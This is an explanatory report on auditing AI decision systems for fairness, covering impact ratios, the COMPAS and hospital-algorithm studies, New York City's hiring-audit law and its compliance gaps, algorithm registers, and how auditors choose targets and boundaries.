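# Socio-technical auditing of AI systems: choosing audit targets, access to data, auditor independence and accountability

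## What a socio-technical audit examines

An audit of an AI system is an independent, evidence-based check against criteria set in advance. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditing in much the same way. The practice is far older in finance than in computing. Employers use AI to screen job applicants, welfare agencies to flag claims, police forces to direct patrols, hospitals to prioritise patients and online platforms to rank posts. A fairness audit typically checks whether such a system treats groups of people differently, and how severe the differences are.

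A socio-technical audit examines the software, the data, the people who act on the output, the procedures they follow and the institution around them. It needs this scope because, as Groves (2024) points out in *Code & conduct*, a system can look harmless in laboratory tests and still produce discriminatory results through the way people use it.

Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, complains that people use "auditing", "evaluation", "impact assessment" and "assurance" interchangeably, and suggests asking what each exercise is for, how broad its questions are and how much control the developer or deployer has over it. The answers make some distinctions fairly easy to draw.

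A benchmark evaluation runs a model on a fixed set of test cases, usually before release. This is a good way to compare models, but Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, argue that it gives a narrow view of a deployed system, which also includes data feeds, other software and users who change their behaviour in response to it. In an impact assessment, an organisation works out whom a system might harm, often before there are any results to check. Certification ends in a formal decision that a product conforms to a standard. The EU AI Act, for example, provides for a CE label and a signed declaration of conformity before a high-risk system goes on the market, and in some cases an independent "notified body" does the assessment. An audit can supply evidence for a certificate, but many audits produce only a published finding.

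### The parties and the auditor's position

In hiring, the *vendor* is the company that builds or sells the screening software, the *deployer* is the employer that uses it, and the *affected person* is the applicant. The *auditee* is the organisation whose system the auditor examines. It could be the vendor or the employer, and the choice matters because the vendor knows how it built the model, while the employer knows who got an interview. New York City's lawmakers moved the audit duty from vendors to employers while drafting Local Law 144, the city's audit law for hiring tools.

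Audits can be grouped into three types by the auditor's relationship to the auditee. In an *internal* audit, the auditee's own staff do the work, and they usually have the most access. Verma and colleagues note that the results of internal audits rarely reach outsiders and that the public does not regard these audits as independent. In a *contracted* audit, the auditee hires an outside firm. Groves calls this a "second-party" audit and gives the civil rights audit that Meta commissioned in 2020 as an example. In an *external* audit, the auditor has no contract with the auditee. Journalists and academics usually work this way. Gender Shades, a 2018 audit of commercial face-analysis products, was an external audit.

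Authors use these labels differently. Verma and colleagues, for instance, count audit firms as external auditors, so it helps to check who hired an "external" auditor before assuming it is independent. Distance from the company can also be useful. Vadlamani and colleagues observe that outside researchers and ordinary users often see behaviour that never appears in controlled tests.

### Selection rates, gaps and ratios

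Most fairness audits start with simple arithmetic. Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for a job, and a screening tool passes 80 of the men and 45 of the women on to interview. The *selection rate* is the share of a group that gets the favourable outcome:

- men: 80 / 200 = 40%
- women: 45 / 150 = 30%

The *demographic parity gap* is the difference between the two rates, here 10 percentage points. The *impact ratio* is one group's rate divided by the most favoured group's rate, here 30 / 40 = 0.75. A ratio of 1 means the rates are equal.

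The gap and the ratio can give quite different impressions. Rates of 90% and 80% also differ by 10 points, but their ratio is 0.89, which looks mild. Rates of 12% and 2% differ by the same 10 points, and their ratio is 0.17. The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. The tool in the example above rejects 60% of the men and 70% of the women, so counting rejections gives a ratio of 60 / 70, or 0.86, for the same tool.

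Small samples make the problem worse because a single selection can change the ratio substantially. If 20 men and 20 women apply and the tool selects 8 men and 6 women, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is again 0.75, but selecting one more woman would raise it to 0.875.

The usual US benchmark for the ratio is four-fifths, or 0.80, so the example falls short. The benchmark comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, adopted in 1978 by four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), federal enforcement agencies will "generally" regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's as evidence of adverse impact.

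The words "generally" and "evidence" matter because the benchmark is a rule of thumb for deciding where an enforcement agency should look, and a ratio of 0.75 does not settle whether an employer broke the law. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out the three-step legal test from the federal statute on employment discrimination. The complainant must first show that a particular employment practice causes the disparity. The employer can then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the complainant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less disparate impact. An impact ratio is relevant only to part of the first step.

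The guidelines may not last. The same US Justice Department opinion, issued in June 2026, concludes that they are unconstitutional because they hold employers liable for unequal effects without regard to likely intent, and so push employers towards race-based decisions. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion does not amend the statute or end private and state-law claims. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has since sent a proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review. Auditors can still compute the ratio, but it is unclear how much weight federal agencies will give it.

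### How a correct statistic can answer the wrong question

The number may describe the wrong thing even when no one disputes the arithmetic or the law. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, trace this to computer science's habit of treating a system as a box with inputs and outputs and leaving out whatever surrounds it. They describe five "traps" that result from this habit. Their running example is the pretrial risk score, a prediction that helps a judge decide whether to release a defendant before trial.

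The *framing trap* is the failure to model the whole system in which fairness is supposed to hold. A risk tool produces scores, but a judge makes the decision that matters to the defendant, which is whether to release them, set bail or detain them. Some judges follow the score, some ignore it and some depart from it in biased ways. Suppose a tool recommends release for 60% of Black defendants and 60% of white defendants, a ratio of 1. Judges accept every such recommendation for white defendants but overrule a quarter of them for Black defendants, and they detain everyone else. The release rates are then 60% for white defendants and 45% for Black defendants, a ratio of 0.75. An auditor who tested only the tool would correctly find no disparity in its recommendations, but would miss the disparity in releases.

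The *portability trap* arises when a tool is moved to a new setting. Software engineers value code that works anywhere, but fairness concerns can differ even between two court districts that use the same score, so a finding from one district may not hold in another.

The *formalism trap* is the belief that a formula can capture everything people mean by fairness. Which errors matter most depends on the setting, and mathematics cannot settle the question. A résumé screen that wrongly rejects someone ends their chance at the job, whereas wrongly passing someone takes up a little of the employer's interviewing time. In a pretrial system, wrongly rating a person as dangerous can keep them in jail. Selbst and colleagues also give the four-fifths benchmark as an example. They say it is incorrect to think of disparate impact as the 80% threshold alone, because the legal analysis also covers the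 employer's reasons and alternatives.

New technology also changes the people around it, and overlooking this is known as the *ripple effect trap*. A judge who sees a score before deciding may defer to it because it looks rigorous, or may resent it. That response may change after a year of seeing scores every day, so results from the first month of use could mislead. At sentencing, a score that predicts reoffending can draw attention towards keeping people locked up and away from other purposes of punishment, such as rehabilitation, that nobody has quantified.

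The last is the *solutionism trap*, which is failing to ask whether the problem needed technology at all. An audit that starts with the tool can recommend a better threshold, but it is poorly suited to noticing that "failure to appear in court" might, in a particular town, be mostly a sign of poverty.

Selbst and colleagues argue from examples and did not measure how often these traps occur in audits. An audit of everything would never end, and they concede that including the entire network of people and things would lose the benefits of abstraction. As a compromise, they propose drawing the boundary to include at least one technical element and one social one. For a risk score, a manageable audit could cover the score and the judge's decision.

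### From housing testers to COMPAS

Social scientists ran audits of this kind long before they audited software. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed studies to detect racial discrimination in housing. In the classic method, a pair of testers who match as closely as possible except for race ask about the same home, and researchers compare how the landlord or agent treats them. In a later variant, researchers send employers equivalent résumés under names such as "Emily" and "Lakisha". Because they assign the names at random, they can attribute a difference in replies to the name. This is harder with live testers, who always differ in other ways besides race.

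Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, proposed applying this method to internet platforms. Their precedent was SABRE, the flight reservation system that American Airlines ran and travel agents across the country used. Airline staff tuned its rankings to favour American's flights, and in 1984 regulators required reservation systems to disclose their ranking criteria on request. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that disclosure would be enough for modern platforms, because harmful behaviour may come from the combination of an algorithm and its data, which reading the code alone would miss. They described four designs besides reading code: collecting what users see, sending automated queries, running fake accounts, and recruiting people as testers, which they considered the most promising.

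They also noted that the early housing studies estimated how common discrimination was across many landlords, none of whom mattered much individually, whereas an audit of a search engine targets one powerful company, which is likely to fight back.

Two years later the news organisation ProPublica published the best-known audit in the field. Its target was COMPAS, Northpointe's commercial score for predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. Reporters used a public records request to get the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They kept the people scored before trial, matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth, and checked who was arrested for a new offence within two years. In a random sample of 400 cases, just under 4% of the matches were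 wrong.

The main comparison covered 7,214 people. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica counted 5 and above as "higher risk". The first row below follows from its published counts:

| ProPublica's two-year results | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rated low risk | 41% | 65% |
| Rated higher risk, among people with no new arrest (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among people with a new arrest (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
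| New arrest, among people rated higher risk (predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica stressed the two middle rows, where the score wrongly marked Black defendants as higher risk about twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe replied that the score was fair because it predicted about equally well for both groups, which is close to what the bottom row shows. The simplest measure, the impact ratio, is 0.63 when a low-risk rating counts as the favourable outcome.

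Both sides could point to real numbers, and some algebra explains why. Let *p* be the share of a group with a new arrest, PPV the predictive value, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates. Then

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different values of *p*, their false positive rates must differ. In ProPublica's data, *p* was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If Black defendants had the white defendants' *p* but kept their own PPV and FNR, their false positive rate would drop from 45% to 27%. Most of the gap ProPublica reported therefore corresponds to the difference in arrest rates. The gap is still harmful, because each false positive is a person with no new arrest who got the wrong label. Arrests are also an imperfect record of crime, since they also depend on whom the police stop.

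ProPublica's audit compared COMPAS scores with later arrests but did not test how judges used the scores, which is the gap that the framing trap describes. It also left out the COMPAS score for failure to appear in court, a common concern in pretrial decisions.

Every audit involves the same chain of decisions, as the COMPAS study illustrates. ProPublica chose as its *target* the recidivism scores in one county, partly because Florida has strong open-records laws. The choice of *criteria*, between error rates and predictive value, largely decided the verdict. The *evidence* came from public records, so ProPublica did not need Northpointe's cooperation. The *auditor* was a newsroom that Northpointe had not hired and could not dismiss. As for the *consequence*, ProPublica could publish its findings but had no power to make the county stop using the score or to make Northpointe change it.

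## How systems are selected for audit

People can select a system for audit only if they know it exists. Florida's open-records laws made it possible for ProPublica to audit COMPAS, but risk scores in places with weaker laws were harder to select, whether or not they were worse.

Systems reach auditors by roughly six routes:

| Route | Who decides | What they need to know first | What tends to escape |
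|---|---|---|---|
| Definition in a law | Lawmakers write it, and often the company applies it to itself | How the tool works and how staff use its output | Tools just outside the wording |
| Size or risk threshold | Lawmakers set it, and a regulator or the company does the measuring | User numbers, or the system's purpose | Small systems with serious effects, and uses that nobody listed |
| Choice by a regulator or public audit office | Officials | That an organisation uses the system | Undisclosed systems, and those beyond the office's powers |
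| Complaint or leak | An affected person or insider starts it, and a regulator, court or journalist takes it up | That a tool played a part in the harm | Harm that the victims cannot see |
| Choice by a journalist or researcher | The investigator | That the system exists and evidence is obtainable | Systems that leave no public trace |
| The company's own choice | Management | What the company itself runs | Systems with results that might embarrass it |

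Size thresholds are the easiest to apply. The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so a user count determines who must comply. A platform with 40 million users is exempt, however harmful its ranking algorithm. The EU AI Act mostly classifies systems by their intended use, so it also covers small ones, but only if lawmakers have listed that use.

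Public audit offices have more freedom, though they depend on what agencies tell them. For a 2023 audit of how New York City governs AI, the state comptroller's office examined a sample of agencies that included the police, the child-welfare agency and the Department of Buildings, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). Buildings officials said they had no AI policies because they did not use AI. But according to The Forum, the department let its facade inspectors use AI tools to find defects and did not require them to report it.

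Complaints have a similar weakness. A New York State Senate (2026) hearing report mentions a class action against Workday, a maker of hiring software, over alleged discrimination in AI résumé screening. To bring such a case, a rejected applicant must first suspect that software contributed to the rejection, and most rejection letters do not mention software.

### Who is covered by Local Law 144

New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) applies to hiring and promotion tools that meet its definition of an "automated employment decision tool". Employers may not use such a tool to screen job candidates, or employees for promotion, unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool. The audit covers race,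 ethnicity and sex, but not age or disability. The law sets no pass mark, so it does not stop an employer that posts an impact ratio of 0.5 from continuing to use the tool.

The statute's definition takes in any process, derived from AI, statistics or similar methods, that issues a "simplified output" such as a score or recommendation and serves to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Read naturally, that could include most software that ranks résumés. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, chose a much narrower reading in 2023. Under *The Rules of the City of New York*, an employer's use of the output counts only if the employer does one of these things:

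- relies on the output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human judgement

Suppose two employers buy the same scoring tool. Employer A gives the score 40% of the weight, an interview 35% and experience 25%, so it needs an audit. Employer B weights all three equally. Because the score no longer carries the most weight, employer B doesn't need an audit unless it also lets the score overrule other conclusions. But the official weights may not reflect how much the score matters in practice. If nearly all of employer B's applicants get the same marks for interview and experience, the score decides who gets the job.

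The rule also has a technical requirement that a computer at least partly identify the inputs and how much each one matters, so it doesn't cover a formula whose weights a manager set by hand. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, point out that this excludes even hand-set weights that are deliberately discriminatory. They also say that the wording narrows the law to deep learning, which seems too strong, since the rule mentions statistical modelling and doesn't single out neural networks. The final version made the requirement slightly broader. According to Mondaq's *NYC issues final regulations on automated employment decision tools law*, it dropped a condition that developers must have refined the model through cross-validation or with training and testing data.

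The dispute was mostly over the phrase "substantially assist". Groves and colleagues read the 46 public comments on the last draft and found that civil society groups frequently wanted the phrase removed, because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry commenters wanted to keep it, and the phrase stayed. Companies had some reason to worry that the law would be too broad. In New York City's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools*, a consulting executive warns that the law could unintentionally cover "virtually any test" and asks the city to limit it to assessments based on AI and machine learning.

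Between July and December 2023, Groves and colleagues also interviewed 16 of the 42 people they had invited from the new audit business. Most liked the spirit of the law but did not think it worked very well. Several blamed the scope, and one said the definition "creates huge loopholes". People who knew how the city had drafted it described lobbying by AI vendors and large employers.

In the audits that did go ahead, vendors held the data and were often reluctant to release it, although the law put the duty on employers. One client had no data on applicants' gender and assumed a 50/50 split because the national population is about half female. The interviewees also disagreed about what an auditor was. Some carried out audits, while others prepared clients for them, advised on fixes or certified that someone else had done the audit properly.

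Sixteen people is a small group, and people who sell audits have a business reason to want a law that covers more employers. But their account of the lobbying fits the written comments, in which vendors asked for narrower definitions and more exceptions.

The narrow definition matters so much because the employer applies it. The employer sets the weights, knows how its recruiters use the scores and decides whether it needs an audit. Applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision, and the city has done little to check it. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that state auditors called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. Enforcement may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with a new commissioner, more money and a new research division, and advises companies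 to inventory their automated hiring tools. That advice came more than three years after enforcement began, which suggests that some companies still have no such inventory.

### Why a missing audit is not a violation

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tried to find out how many employers had posted the audit reports and notices the law requires. In October and November 2023, 155 student investigators at Cornell University checked 391 employers. They spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages, roughly as long as a dedicated applicant might. The researchers then checked what the students had found and emailed employers to ask whether the students had missed anything.

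| | Employers | Audit reports | Notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for a missing document, so the study cannot establish that about 95% of these employers broke the law. The employer may not use a hiring tool, or may use one and have decided, rightly or wrongly, that the law does not apply. It may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have kept its audit private, or posted it somewhere hard to find. Or it may send its notices by email or post, which the law allows and which the students could not see because they did not apply for jobs.

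Some of these employers are breaking the law and others are not, but outsiders cannot tell which from their websites. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". It prevents outsiders from counting the violators, although they can count the employers that visibly comply.

The employers' replies support this reading. Of the 26 that answered the emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. If so, the law changed that company's behaviour, even though a student looking for its audit would have found none.

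Nobody knows how many of the 391 employers the law covered, so any later paper that calls them all "covered employers" overstates the result. If all 18 employers that posted audits were covered, the share of covered employers with a posted audit would be 18% if the law covered 100 employers and 90% if it covered 20. Even some of the 18 may not have been covered, since one employer stated in a long disclaimer with its audit that its tool did not fall under the law.

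The 5% is also a poor estimate for the city's employers in general. Wright and colleagues began with employers that had recently hired Cornell graduates and added the country's top 100 internship providers, so the list leans towards professional jobs. They also added employers from a pilot study, which had found audits from 14 of them. After removing firms in distant states, they drew the 391 at random from the remaining 511. If all 14 pilot employers were still on the list, a random draw would be expected to include about 11. That could account for more than half of the 18 audits, although some of the 14 may have been on the list anyway because they had hired Cornell graduates.

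### Why nearly every published ratio passes

The audits that employers did publish look very favorable. Wright and colleagues write that 96% of published audit reports included impact ratios above 0.8, the four-fifths benchmark. That figure is hard to reproduce because employers had posted 18 reports, of which 13 were unique since some employers shared a vendor's report, and no whole number of reports out of 13 or 18 comes to 96%. The paper's count of individual impact ratios is clearer, with 9 of 386 below 0.8, so 97.7% met the benchmark.

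A pass rate for ratios is also different from a pass rate for audits. The average report has about 30 ratios, so the nine low ones could all be in one report, leaving 12 of the 13 clean, or be spread over nine reports, leaving only four clean. The most favoured group always has a ratio of exactly 1, so if the 386 include those ratios, some of the passes were automatic.

New York's employers may happen to use fair tools, but selective publication could produce the same picture from much worse results. Suppose 100 employers commission audits, and 40 of the audits are clean, meaning they find no ratio below 0.8. If 24 of the employers with clean audits publish them, and one of the other 60 employers does, the public sees a pass rate of 96% (24 of 25), while the rate across all 100 audits is 40%.

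Employers have a motive to behave this way, because a low ratio on a public website is useful evidence for a lawyer suing the company. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for ignoring the law at $547,500 a year and note that a discrimination case can cost much more. Enforcement also relied on complaints, and as far as they knew, nobody had yet made one.

Auditors told Groves and colleagues that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below the four-fifths (0.8) threshold. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas. The employer did not answer their questions, and it may have taken the report down because it had stopped using the tool.

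Choices made during the audit can also make the results look better. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows of data that would give "stellar results". The city's rules also let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The published reports omitted 20% of their impact ratios for this reason, mostly those of indigenous groups. This is defensible because ratios from tiny samples vary widely, but applicants from those groups learn nothing from the audit.

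Wright and colleagues say their data cannot prove selective publication, but it seems the most plausible explanation for at least part of the pattern. The published audits are therefore not a reliable basis for estimating how fair hiring tools in New York are.

### Public registers and what agencies leave out

Much of this uncertainty exists because there is no list of who uses which systems. Some governments now publish one for their own systems. New York City's agencies must report their algorithmic tools every year, and NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) lists 86 tools from 19 agencies for 2025, up from 55 the year before.

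A good entry helps an auditor get started. The child-welfare agency, for instance, lists a model that ranks families by how likely they are to apply for a homeless shelter within a year. Staff use the ranking as one way to find families for 100 housing vouchers. The entry also shows that the agency has used the model since April 2023, that no outside vendor supplied it and that it draws only on the agency's own records. The auditor can see that a mistake might deprive a family of a chance at housing, and can ask which families the records are likely to miss.

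The register's definition is wider than the hiring rule's, because a tool qualifies if it assists in a decision that materially affects the public, even if it does not outweigh every other factor. Route Fifty's *How NYC government is using AI* (2026) notes that entries range from decades-old models that match ambulance crews with hospitals to recent versions of ChatGPT.

The weak point is that agencies report on themselves. In 2025, 58 agencies took part and 39 listed no tools, including the Department of Buildings, with its facade inspectors. An empty list, like a missing hiring audit, is hard to interpret because the agency may have no tools, may have read the definition narrowly, or may not know what its staff and contractors use.

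According to City & State, the state comptroller's follow-up report of 27 August 2026 found that the city still has no complete inventory of AI tools, relies on agencies to report their own and has no formal process for the public to raise concerns. Smart Cities Dive adds that agencies were not reporting their use clearly and that there was still no consensus on what counts as AI. The city replied, correctly, that the latest register contained a record number of tools, but the increase could reflect better reporting, more tools or both, and the number of unreported tools could also have grown. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability is supposed to assess the tools and take complaints. It was due by June, and City Hall has said that the budget includes six positions for it.

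New York State has had much the same problem. In its first inventory, only 13 of roughly 100 agencies reported AI that could directly affect the public, and New York Focus' *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use* (2026) found that several high-profile programmes were missing. The reporters could spot these gaps because they already knew about the programmes, but it would have been much harder for them to notice that an obscure system was missing.

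The Dutch government opened a national algorithm register in December 2022. Public bodies entered their own systems, at first without a general legal duty to do so. A voluntary register tends to attract the organisations most comfortable with scrutiny, which are probably not the ones an auditor most needs to find.

An auditor can check a register against sources that its contributors do not control, such as purchasing records, budgets and interviews with front-line staff. If the auditor finds contracts for scoring software at an agency that reported no systems, the register has a gap and the software is a candidate for an audit.

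### Targeted and random selection

Even with a perfect list of systems, auditors cannot examine them all. They can target the systems where problems seem most likely or select systems at random. Auditors usually find more harm per audit by targeting, but they can use random selection to estimate how common harm is.

The New York City register contains a good example of targeting, although the targets are child-welfare cases, not AI systems. The city's child-welfare agency opens about 50,000 investigations a year, and its quality team can review about 3,000 of them. A model predicts which children are most likely to suffer severe harm, and the team reviews the cases ranked highest.

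Some invented numbers show the trade-off. Suppose 5% of the 50,000 investigations, or 2,500, contain a serious error by staff. A random sample of 3,000 would include about 150 of them. If errors are three times as common among the cases the model ranks highest as they are overall, a targeted sample of 3,000 would include about 450, so targeting is clearly better for a team that wants to fix errors.

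But a manager who saw 450 errors in 3,000 reviews might conclude that staff get 15% of all cases wrong, when the true rate is 5%. The random sample would usually come within about 0.8 percentage points of the true rate. With targeted reviews, if the model systematically gives low scores to a certain kind of dangerous case, the team will also rarely review such cases and may never learn that the model is missing them.

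The team could avoid much of this by reviewing the top 2,500 cases and another 500 drawn at random from the rest. With the same invented error rates, it would find about 400 errors instead of 450, but it could estimate the error rate among the unreviewed cases to within about two percentage points.

The same reasoning applies to choosing AI systems, except that there are far fewer to choose from. Suppose 30% of the 86 tools on New York City's register have a serious flaw, and an audit office can examine 20 of them. A random 20 would include about six flawed tools, but an estimate of the overall rate based on that sample could easily be off by 18 percentage points in either direction. An office with a small budget is probably better off picking most targets by how much damage they could do.

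Random selection can still help find systems that nobody has reported. A random sample represents only the list it comes from, so sampling the 86 registered tools would reveal nothing about the unregistered ones. The comptroller could instead randomly select ten of the 39 agencies that reported no tools and search their contracts and offices thoroughly. If several were using unreported tools, the city would have its first decent estimate of how much its register leaves out.

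## Setting the boundaries and criteria of an audit

Once auditors have a system, they have to decide how much of its surroundings to include. In hiring, they have roughly four options. They can test the model alone, by comparing the scores it gives to men and women. They can also test the tool together with its users, by checking whom recruiters invite after seeing the scores. A wider audit covers the whole decision process, from the job advert to the offer. The widest covers the institution as well, including who wrote the job requirements, who bought the software and what happens when an applicant complains.

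The same employer can pass an audit with one of these boundaries and fail an audit with another. Geography and timing matter as well. According to the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, Meta's 2020 civil rights audit covered only the United States, while critics were also scrutinising its human rights record in other countries.

### How small gaps compound

Suppose 8,000 men and 8,000 women apply to a large employer, which screens their CVs, gives an online test to those who pass the screening, and interviews those who pass the test. At each stage, 50% of the remaining men and 45% of the remaining women pass, which gives an impact ratio of 0.9.

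| | Men left | Women left | Ratio at this stage | Ratio so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 8,000 | 8,000 | | |
| Passed CV screen | 4,000 | 3,600 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Passed online test | 2,000 | 1,620 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Passed interview | 1,000 | 729 | 0.9 | 0.729 |

Every stage passes the four-fifths benchmark, but the whole process has a ratio of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 and fails. If different vendors supplied the CV screen and the online test, each could publish an accurate audit showing that its own tool passes. For three equal stages to reach 0.8 overall, each would need a ratio of about 0.93.

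Gaps at different stages can also cancel out. If women pass the CV screen at 0.75 times the men's rate and then pass the interview at 1.33 times the men's rate, the overall ratio is 1, and an auditor who looks only at job offers will miss the problem with the CV screen. To combine the stages, the auditor has to divide the women's rate by the men's at each stage and multiply the results. Multiplying the published impact ratios would give the wrong answer, because they divide by the favoured group's rate, which is the men's at the CV screen and the women's at the interview. Both ratios would be 0.75, and their product would be 0.56.

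### The Barcelona Activa audit

Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, followed a real hiring process through most of its length. Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, matches job seekers with employers and searches for candidates with a commercial platform called TalentClue. The data cover about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022. Each entry pairs one candidate with one vacancy, so the same person can appear many times. The process has seven stages:

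1. An employer submits a vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to an analyst.
3. The analyst turns the requirements into keywords and filters.
4. The analyst runs a search in TalentClue.
5. TalentClue returns the matching profiles.
6. The analyst reviews them and draws up a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews candidates and makes the decision.

Overall, men and women did about equally well. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, and the difference was not statistically significant. Those shares imply an impact ratio of about 0.93. The shortlists look worse when split by type of job:

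| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

Women also matched with vacancies that paid €1,147 a year less on average, and the gap persisted within 15 of 20 sectors. Among candidates aged 46 to 55, the ratio for women was 0.77. Nobody aged 55 or over appeared in the data, although that group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. The agency may not have reached older people, or analysts or employers may have excluded them, or someone may have cut them from the dataset.

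The shortlisting ratio for non-binary candidates was 0.295, the lowest of the gender results, but it rests on only 285 records. About 10 of those led to a shortlisting, compared with about 34 at the men's rate. If the records are entries rather than individual people, as the similar counts for men and women suggest, they could represent far fewer than 285 people, and the significance test would overstate the certainty. Galdón-Clavell also reports that the agency forwarded no non-binary candidates to employers, but the forwarding rate for Spanish candidates would produce only one or two out of 285.

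The auditor could see very little of stages 3 to 5. TalentClue's vendor did not tell the agency or the auditor how the platform matches and ranks profiles, and did not share any fairness tests of its own with them. TalentClue also lets analysts filter by sex and age, and nobody records which filters they use, so an analyst could have excluded every woman from a search with no record of it.

The biggest gap in the data is that the auditor had no information on candidates' skills, qualifications or work experience, so the audit cannot show whether women fared worse than equally qualified men. Suppose 50% of the men and 34% of the women considered for mid-salary jobs held a required certificate, and analysts shortlisted 16% of the people with it and 3% of those without, regardless of sex. The shortlisting rates would be 9.5% for men and 7.4% for women, almost exactly what the audit found. This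 would point to stage 1 instead of stage 6, though the agency could still be at fault because the requirement might be unnecessary. Galdón-Clavell accepts that the data cannot separate the effects of the candidate pool, the platform and the analysts.

Some of the paper's figures are also hard to reconcile. It reports more than 240,000 records each for men and women, yet 24% of the 497,000 entries lack gender. Men's overall shortlisting rate is 11.89%, which is higher than their rate in any of the three salary bands, so the salary comparison must leave out many entries or count them differently. The near-equal hiring result also relies on incomplete records, because the agency does not systematically collect employers' decisions.

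The result also depends on the year audited. The shortlisting gap between men and women fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while the overall shortlisting rate roughly halved. Halving both groups' rates would have cut the gap only to about 3.3 points, so women's chances relative to men's also seem to have improved, for reasons the audit could not identify.

An EU research project funded the audit, and its conditions limited the audit to bias and fairness. The auditor had flagged privacy and governance as possible risks but did not assess them quantitatively. The paper's only author works at Eticas, the firm that carried out the audit using its own method. The paper recommends continuous monitoring with support from outside evaluation providers, a service that a firm like Eticas could sell. None of this makes the findings wrong, but another team should check them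 against the original data.

### What the system predicts

Even with a sensible boundary, an auditor can test a system against the wrong goal. The developer of a prediction system has to choose something measurable to predict, and an auditor who accepts that choice also accepts the values behind it.

The best-known example is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), which studied a commercial score that helps US hospitals choose patients for a programme offering extra nursing and primary care appointments. It used records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified automatically, and the hospital asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

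The developer had trained the algorithm to predict medical spending over the next year. It was fair by that standard. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients later averaged $35,541 in costs and white patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of conditions, partly because of barriers to getting care, so an accurate forecast of spending understated how sick they were.

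To see how much the choice mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same kind of data and changed only what each one predicted. They then looked at the top 3% of patients under each model:

| Model predicts | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
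| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three models worked reasonably well, though the model that predicted illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients while finding fewer of the most expensive patients. Predicting costs is defensible if the programme exists to save money, but it is a poor choice if the programme exists to help the sickest patients. An auditor cannot determine from statistics which purpose is right, but can ask the hospital to state its purpose and test the score against that. Counting conditions is also a value choice, since it gives high blood pressure and kidney failure the same weight.

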